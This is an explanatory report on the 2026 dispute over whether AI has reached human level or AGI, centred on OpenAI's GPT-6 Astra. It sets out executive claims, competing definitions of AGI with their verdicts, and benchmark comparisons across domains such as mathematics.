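# Has AI Reached Human Level? Current Capabilities, the Dispute over AGI, and the Effects on Software and Work

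## What is being claimed when people say AI has reached human level?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth and level of human intelligence. For years it was a distant research goal, and several companies have made building it their stated aim. In September 2026, senior executives at two of the best-known AI companies said publicly that AGI had arrived. Other people looked at the same product and test results and said it had not. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use the same term to make different claims.

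On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and guessed that most people would place the threshold somewhere around Astra, the model before it or the one after it. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contract with Microsoft depended on the term any longer and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026),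 in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took that answer to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

On Sunday 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted "AGI has arrived" on X. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, which is a reason to give his word little weight, though it isn't evidence about Astra either way. OpenAI had at least as much to gain, but its official account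 listed test results and never used the term. On the same Sunday OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution because, in his view, no lab could yet align its models (make them do what their developers intend) and monitor them well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His concern is about what the models can do and doesn't depend on whether anyone calls them AGI.

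AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and that Marcus answered Huang by citing a test of his own. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed ten very different tasks, with success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg mentions three of them: writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Even this concrete list leaves open which humans "human level" refers to, since almost any adult can laugh at a film but almost none can write the screenplay.

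### Three claims under one phrase

People who say AI has reached human level may mean that it matches people on many tasks, that it is now good enough to reshape software development and other work, or that AGI has arrived. Test results are relevant to the first claim. Assessing the second requires looking at what firms and workers are actually doing. The third can't be tested against any evidence until AGI is defined.

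Even the modest first claim is incomplete unless the speaker says which people "human level" refers to (average adults, working professionals or top experts) and on what task AI equals their performance. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made this complaint about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She asked which humans, smarter at what, and using what tools.

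The second claim can be true without the third. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", but forecasts that the next five years will be "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard". The web remade retail and publishing without anyone thinking it was intelligent. Halperin's boom is a forecast, and determining whether AI has already changed work requires data on firms and jobs.

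The first can also be true without the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that almost no adult could solve, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* groups with tests of computer workflows across professions. An employer who knew only the mathematics score might give the model routine office work and then find that somebody had to check and redo much of it. However, this gap was closing quickly, as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 18.1% on AutomationBench. A tool that often fails can also still pay for itself where its failures are easy to spot.

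### Language models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

Astra is a language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next word in a passage of text. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a program cannot do this well without learning grammar and a great deal about the world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues there that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. A person with brain damage can lose the use of words and still play chess or do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas says that a language model's linguistic abilities are not cleanly separate from its reasoning. OpenAI then trained Astra further with reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scores well.

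A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a code interpreter. Fried reports that in OpenAI's demonstration video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Many agents reach software through a connector that a developer has written for it. Astra can also operate a computer directly, through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Some earlier models could do this too, but less well. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of that skill, OpenAI reports scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for Astra. Brockman told Stratechery that the technology is now good enough to serve as "almost this universal connector", which would let agents use the many programs that have no connector.

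Another question is how much supervision an agent needs. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it did. "But I had to sit there babysitting it for three hours," Halperin said. A tester who looked only at the outcome would record a success and miss the three hours of supervision. This was one person's experience with the model before Astra, so it is only an illustration.

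Every agent has a harness, the software that supplies the model's memory, tools and instructions during a task. The harness matters a great deal, partly because of how it handles memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job fills it up. Until recently, the model would usually summarise its work and continue from the summary, but each summary could lose details, such as why an attempted repair had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can now keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. Brockman says he is somewhat surprised by how much writing things down in a scratchpad has helped these systems.

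The same model can perform very differently in two harnesses. On a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in the test-makers' standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. Adding more to a harness can also hurt performance. Brockman says that many of the instructions OpenAI staff had carefully written for earlier models made Astra's work worse. When people say that a model can do something, they are usually describing a model and a harness together.

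ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from benchmarks, and critics of the September announcements focused on how much benchmarks can prove. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for general intelligence. He also promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. It is a good challenge, but Walsh made it within days of the launch and gave no examples.

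### Tasks and jobs

A task is a bounded piece of work with a result that somebody can check, such as translating a page or finding a bug. A job includes many tasks, along with choosing among them, handling unforeseen problems, and answering for the outcome. Benchmarks test tasks, so matching people on a long list of them does not by itself show that AI can do a person's job.

Brockman told Stratechery that, about a month before a deadline in the design of OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, the company's model had already found some improvements that the engineers knew were correct. The engineers left the model running to find more instead of spending the month reading the changes until they understood them. When they later read through the results, they found a number of improvements that had been on their own list but that they would never have got round to making.

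The model did work that engineers would otherwise have done themselves or, more likely, left undone. But the engineers had set up the design process so that they could verify a change without reading it. They also decided that the reading could wait, and they remained responsible for the chip. Brockman thinks people will keep this kind of accountability. He runs a company that sells the technology and would naturally prefer this outcome, so his opinion deserves some caution. He does acknowledge that jobs are changing. He says software engineers are giving up choosing libraries and placing semicolons, and are becoming something like managers who provide direction, judgement and feedback. A job can survive after most of its old tasks have gone, but it can also shrink until an employer needs fewer people to do it. We can't tell which will happen from the distinction between tasks and jobs.

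### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. Few people noticed the phrase. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel, a researcher who needed a book title. Goertzel's circle then adopted it.

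The group was older than the name. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, a lean time for the field, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". "General" referred to breadth, and set the group's ambition apart from programs that did one thing, such as playing chess. How capable the machine should be was a separate matter. The first large language models were general but barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way to something higher.

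Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness. He argues that AGI in the older sense arrived with the language models of several years ago, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay. If they are right, AGI arrived before it could do much of anyone's job, so the third claim can be true without the second.

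Other veterans of the same movement disagree. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's models and learn better from much less text. Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first objection is odd, because doing what he can do, but faster, would count as human level in the ordinary sense of the term.

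### Claims and denials in 2026

The speakers in this list, which runs from February to September, put the arrival of AGI anywhere from several years ago to an unknown future date.

- February: four academics argued in an essay in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence.
- March: Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here. Fridman had supplied the test, Fortune (2026) reported: could AI start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion? In September Gil Luria, a technology analyst, was still calling such a company "a hypothetical".
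- April: Brockman said of text-based models, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that "it is going to go to AGI". This was a forecast, five months before he welcomed reporters to the AGI era.
- 3 September: Brockman made his remarks at the Astra launch. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said the same day that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.
- 5 September: Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI".
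- 6 September: Huang posted that AGI had arrived, his third such declaration by Fortune's count. He did not mention the billion-dollar company.
- 7 September: Information Age published the doubts of Walsh and Johnson. It also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Johnson does not believe that Astra is AGI, on the ground that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That argument counts against a confident denial as much as against Huang.
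- 9 September: Roytburg reported Halperin's denial, which took a well-educated adult as the standard.
- 17 September: Musser published the doubts of Goertzel and Bach, together with Agüera y Arcas's view that the date had passed years before.

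## What would count as AGI, and what verdict does each definition give today?

Brockman and Huang left "AGI" undefined, but other people have published definitions precise enough to apply to Astra and its rivals. These definitions set different thresholds and also measure different things. Some measure the work a system can do, some its mental abilities, and others how fast it learns, regardless of what it can already do. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several of them to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition that lets the claimant choose the tasks. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing or the learning of new skills. It couldn't be settled under an economic definition, because there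 wasn't enough evidence on whether AI can replace workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't establish whether Astra meets any of these definitions.

### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (early 2026), took this to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and judged that AI clearly did not meet that standard. This reading is stricter than the wording requires, since "most" could mean anything over half.

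It is also unclear whether "half" refers to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and each measure would give a different answer. Aguilera Briones adds that the charter doesn't specify how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, how much it can cost or how long it can take. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, and if plumbing and nursing count, there is a lot of work that a language model without a body can't do.

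Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In surveys from before 2026, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which most readers would take to be the same thing.

Nobody has published the necessary evidence for Astra. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no Astra result on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks, which leaves the economic criterion open. So when Brockman announced his personal belief in AGI at Astra's launch, OpenAI had published no test of the model against the most relevant part of its own definition. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench gives little reason to think it would meet the economic criterion.

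### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed to replace the yes-or-no question with a grid called Levels of AGI. One side of the grid separates narrow systems from general ones. The other ranks performance against people, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds:

- Level 1, Emerging: about equal to an unskilled person.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
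- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human.

Level 0 is software without AI. In this list, "skilled" means comparing a machine's translations with a translator's, not with those of a random adult who may speak only one language. As Todd says, employers don't hire randomly selected humans for most jobs.

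Narrow systems can rank high on the grid. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with the grammar checker Grammarly at Expert and the Go program AlphaGo at Virtuoso, both in the narrow column. The chatbots of 2024 were far more versatile but reached only Emerging in the general column, because a general system has to meet a level's threshold across most tasks. Excellent mathematics can't make up for poor planning. Competent AGI is the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

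*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the grid treats generality as binary. A system that did half of all office tasks at Expert level would be neither narrow nor general in any useful sense. They propose five degrees of breadth instead. The grid also refers to a wide range of non-physical tasks, including ones that require a system to monitor its own thinking, without giving a fixed list.

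In early 2026 Todd still placed the best systems at the Emerging level. They were worse than almost all humans at managing projects longer than a couple of days, simple web navigation, dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and learning from experience beyond about a week of context. Todd also noted that they couldn't match children at Pokémon. Some of this is now out of date. Astra learns unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person, and it is better than its predecessors at operating a computer. No published test measures whether it has reached the level of the median skilled adult across most tasks.

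### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out how DeepMind would now go about measuring it. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
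- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

In this procedure, testers first run the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training, and an independent party audits the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they report the percentage of those people the system beats for each faculty.

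This human standard differs from the one DeepMind used in 2023. A system could beat the median school-leaver in all ten faculties and still be much worse at accounting than the median accountant. The framework makes it easier to rule out human-level generality than to confirm it. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lagged in even one faculty would clearly fail to match the generality of human intelligence. But they say even a score at the 99th percentile in every faculty would call for further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

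It has delivered neither so far. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Their ten faculties also leave out, among other things, response speed, creativity and what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Because they would test the whole system, tools included, a better harness can raise its measured intelligence. They compare this, a little uneasily, to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

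### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives real models numerical scores. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, the critic who later answered Huang.

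To turn this into a test, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from a century of data on how people's test scores correlate. They take ten broad abilities from it and give each 10 points, so a total of 100% means AGI. Many of the individual tests are easy for people, such as saying what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored as follows.

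| Ability | GPT-5's points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |
| **Total** | **57** |

GPT-4, from 2023, had scored 27. The gain of 30 points in two years came from seven of the ten abilities. The other three scores didn't change. Both models scored 3 for speed, 0 for storing new information in long-term memory, and 4 for retrieving information from it, which includes not making things up.

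Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills and the specialist know-how that employers pay for, and they state that their score doesn't predict automation. A system could therefore score 100% and still be no use as a tax lawyer, or score well below that and replace many workers.

These scores are for 2025 models, and the table stops at GPT-5, so it has no score for Astra, which may do better. Todd expected even GPT-5.4, an intermediate model, to improve on 57% with a good harness, especially in memory, but strongly doubted that it would reach 100% in every ability. Scoring Astra's memory would take some judgement. The tests include recalling the gist of a story or film later on, and sticking to a user's corrections over time without a reminder. Astra can keep notes and search them, so it might pass some of these tests, but an assessor would have to decide whether searching a notes file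 counts as remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the tasks so that anyone could check them by hand, which means somebody could work out Astra's score fairly easily.

### What one zero does to the total

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it is misleading to read a total of 57% as a little over halfway to human level, because adding up the points lets excellent mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. In people, abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning uses working memory, and learning requires storing what is learned.

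Fourati's alternative is the generalised mean. Write each ability as a percentage of human level, so that GPT-5's scores become 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Call these s₁ to s₁₀. The mean is then

M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0 it is, by definition, the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which small values dominate, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest score.

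The geometric mean shows the problem most clearly. It is based on the product of GPT-5's ten scores, so the zero for memory storage makes it zero, whatever the other nine are. The table below gives the result for GPT-5's actual scores and for two hypothetical versions that differ only in memory storage.

| Memory storage | Ordinary average (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) |
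|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (actual) | 57 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 57 | 50 | 39 | 9 |
| 30 | 60 | 57 | 54 | 49 |

Raising the memory storage score from 0 to 30 adds 3 points to the ordinary average and 54 to the geometric mean. But more than two thirds of those 54 points come from the step from 0 to 1, which might amount to remembering one more item on a list. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on how the tester marks a nearly complete failure.

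Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001 and gets a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. (Fourati's starting total is 58, one point above the published table.) The 16 depends heavily on how small the replacement is relative to the scores. It matches scores that run from 0 to 1. If they run from 0 to 100, as in Fourati's statement of the formula, the same replacement gives about 10. Fourati's headline figure, the average of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1, is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

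Fourati finds some support in ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%, closer to 24 than to 58. This support is weak, because percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close. The underlying objection to simple averaging is stronger. A person with severe amnesia, for example, may reason and converse normally but be unable to form new memories. The geometric mean would give this person zero, which is absurd as a measure of intelligence, but an ordinary average would hide that the person can't hold most jobs.

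The choice of mean affects how close a system appears to AGI, but not whether it qualifies. Each ability's score is capped at 100, so every version of the formula gives 100 only when all ten abilities score 100.

In psychology, general intelligence means the statistical tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, rather than having a large number of abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for the same pattern among language models, using benchmarks as the tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in people. By this definition, AI already has general intelligence, and more of it than people do. But newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which would produce much of this pattern by itself, and the pattern would hold just as well if every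 model performed poorly. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the figure fell from 92% to 64% once models specialised for reasoning appeared in late 2024, but there were only four models for that last period, so the fall is suggestive at best.

### Learning as efficiently as a person

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. He rejects adding up skills because a developer with enough training data can make a system good at a known task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* extends his definition to AGI, which it describes as being able to learn any skill that people can learn, and no less efficiently than they do.

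ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions, the moves a player makes in a game while working out its unstated rules. It tests models in two harnesses. In the one that lets a model use its developer's features for managing long conversations, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but says Astra has passed human parity on this measure. People are still far cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, whereas a run of the whole test with Astra cost at least $17,000. Counting actions also leaves out Astra's training, which included much more text than any human player has read.

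The word "any" is difficult too, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while skills such as calming an angry customer or running a building site have neither. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the games in its standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down. Astra scored 62.7% there, so it falls short by ARC Prize's own account, although by less than ARC Prize had expected.

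### Universal intelligence

All the definitions so far use people as the yardstick. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), tried to do without one. Their informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their formal version is a single sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

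The symbols stand for the following:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions.
- μ is one environment, such as a game of chess or a guessing game with coins. It sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
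- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about a thousandth of that. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily because they think that an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits its observations, and that a test should reward this.

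Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a very low total. Its V is very high for chess, but chess takes many bits to describe, so its weight is tiny. Deep Blue gets almost nothing in the other environments because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one would score higher, because it would pick up a little reward in a huge number of simple environments.

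Nobody can calculate Υ for Astra or for a person, because no program can work out K for every environment. The weights can only be approximated, and they also depend on which basic programming language the tester uses to measure length. Legg and Hutter argue that the difference between reasonable languages is a small constant. But each extra bit halves the weight, so a constant of ten bits can change a weight about a thousandfold, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial". *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the measure is a theoretical definition that isn't meant to be applied directly to real systems. Even an exact score wouldn't tell us whether a system was AGI, because the formula contains no human threshold. The measure's lasting contribution is the idea that generality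 means doing reasonably well in many environments, which Legg later used in DeepMind's levels.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) offers a more practical version of the same idea. It defines a model's generality as its average performance over whatever mix of tasks people care about. A tester can calculate that average, at least from a sample, but the result depends on who chooses the mix, and the definition still sets no score at which a model becomes AGI.

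### Ten tasks and some older tests

The test that Marcus cited against Huang began as a bet with Brundage. On 30 December 2024, the two agreed on ten tasks, which *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* groups by the kind of person who could do them. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

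- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
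- The most capable people alive: write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

The bet leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because the two men didn't want progress in hardware to decide it. A panel of judges will settle the result and may allow some tailoring to each task, on the order of $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but not ten completely separate systems.

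Passing requires eight of the ten tasks. A system that did all six in the first two groups would still need two of the four tasks that almost no human can do. Every ordinary adult and nearly every expert fails this test. Although passing would be strong evidence of generality, failing would be only weak evidence against it.

The judges haven't ruled and aren't due to until the end of 2027, but there is evidence on at least the tenth task. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society reports OpenAI's account that a stronger internal model produced the proof and Astra converted it into a checkable form, and notes that the proof still needed independent scrutiny. The conversion is a single instance of the tenth task, for which Marcus and Brundage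 suggest 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas. The case also shows how a judge could credit one system with too much, because the discovery and the conversion came from different systems.

AGI Society makes this point in a comparison, published on 10 September, of Astra against older proposals going back to Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a human. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it. In the Coffee Test, from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen, which requires a body that Astra doesn't have. The Employment Test, from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, is whether machines can do the jobs that people get paid for. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.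 It concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and that several proposed parts of general intelligence have not been directly evaluated on Astra.

### The proposal to drop the term

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for giving up on AGI altogether. The group includes Yann LeCun, another founder of modern AI. They argue that humans aren't general either, because we are good at what evolution needed us to be good at and don't notice what we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer program beats him.

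Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides can be right, because a brain that could learn anything computable in principle can still learn only a little of it in a lifetime.

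Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, though it drops the word "general" and the human benchmark.

Goldfeder and colleagues also find a fault in each rival definition. Some of these criticisms are fair, such as that OpenAI's wording would require testing against an endlessly growing list of tasks. But "any task humans can do" is just as long a list. They also cite a theorem against Legg and Hutter's definition, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. That theorem counts all problems equally, whereas Legg and Hutter weight them differently. SAI also depends on which tasks are useful, which Goldfeder and colleagues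 leave others to decide. They set no speed at which a system would qualify, so SAI gives no verdict on Astra either.

By some definitions, AGI has arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Astra meets a definition the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, and calls the result "competent AGI", the first of its four stages. DeepMind's Competent level is a different category. Forrester sells its full report on the subject to clients, so I would give more weight to a yes from someone with less to gain.

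### The verdicts side by side

"Unmeasured" in this table means that there is no published result for a late-2026 system.

| Definition | Criterion | Verdict on late-2026 systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Unmeasured; Todd judged it unmet in early 2026 |
| DeepMind's levels | Competent AGI: at least the median skilled adult across most non-physical tasks | Unmeasured; Todd placed early-2026 systems one level lower, at Emerging |
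| DeepMind's cognitive framework | Compares a system with adults in ten faculties; no single pass mark | Unmeasured; hypothetical profiles only |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Unmeasured; GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| Fourati's coherence measure | The same abilities, with a penalty for imbalance | Unmeasured; GPT-5 scored 24% in 2025 |
| ARC Prize | Acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not AGI on current evidence; Astra passed human parity in actions but scored 62.7% in the standard harness |
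| Legg and Hutter | Weighted reward across all computable environments | No verdict possible; exact calculation is impossible and there is no human threshold |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten varied tasks | Undecided until the end of 2027 |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Adapts to exceed humans at any human task, and to other useful tasks | Unmeasured; no qualifying speed |
| Forrester | Its own definition of "competent AGI" | Met, according to Forrester |

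## In which kinds of task does AI now match or beat people?

Most definitions of AGI have no published result for a late-2026 system, but there is plenty of evidence on particular kinds of task. In this table, "crossed" means AI does at least as well as the people named. Several verdicts are judgement calls, because many benchmarks have no human score.

| Domain | Compared with | Latest figure | Threshold |
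|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Research mathematicians | 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems resolved in six months (December 2026) | Crossed for finding proofs, not for explaining them |
| Science questions | Specialists in each field | 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (November 2026) | Crossed against any one person, not against all the specialists together |
| Scientific research | Working scientists | 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science (September 2026) | Partly crossed |
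| Coding benchmarks | Professional programmers | 70 on the Coding Agent Index (September 2026) | Partly crossed |
| Computer use | Office workers; top video game players | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit (September 2026) | Partly crossed |
| Conversation | Ordinary adults | Judges took the AI for the human 73% of the time (2025) | Crossed for short chats |
| Visual perception | Ordinary adults | 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro (September 2026) | Partly crossed |
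| Learning over weeks | Ordinary adults | 0 out of 10 for GPT-5 (2025) | Not crossed at the last score |
| Physical work | Manual workers | No score against people | Not shown |

### Mathematics

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score that close to 100% leaves little room to measure further progress, so researchers have turned to problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August. An AI has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget.

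OpenAI made the largest release of this kind on 6 October, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of these problems and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems that no mathematician had solved, and it fully solved about 6% of them. A result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a rate of repair that they consider normal for work at the frontier.

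One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function. The function's zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis puts all of them on the centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing part of the strip. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. As a result, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8).

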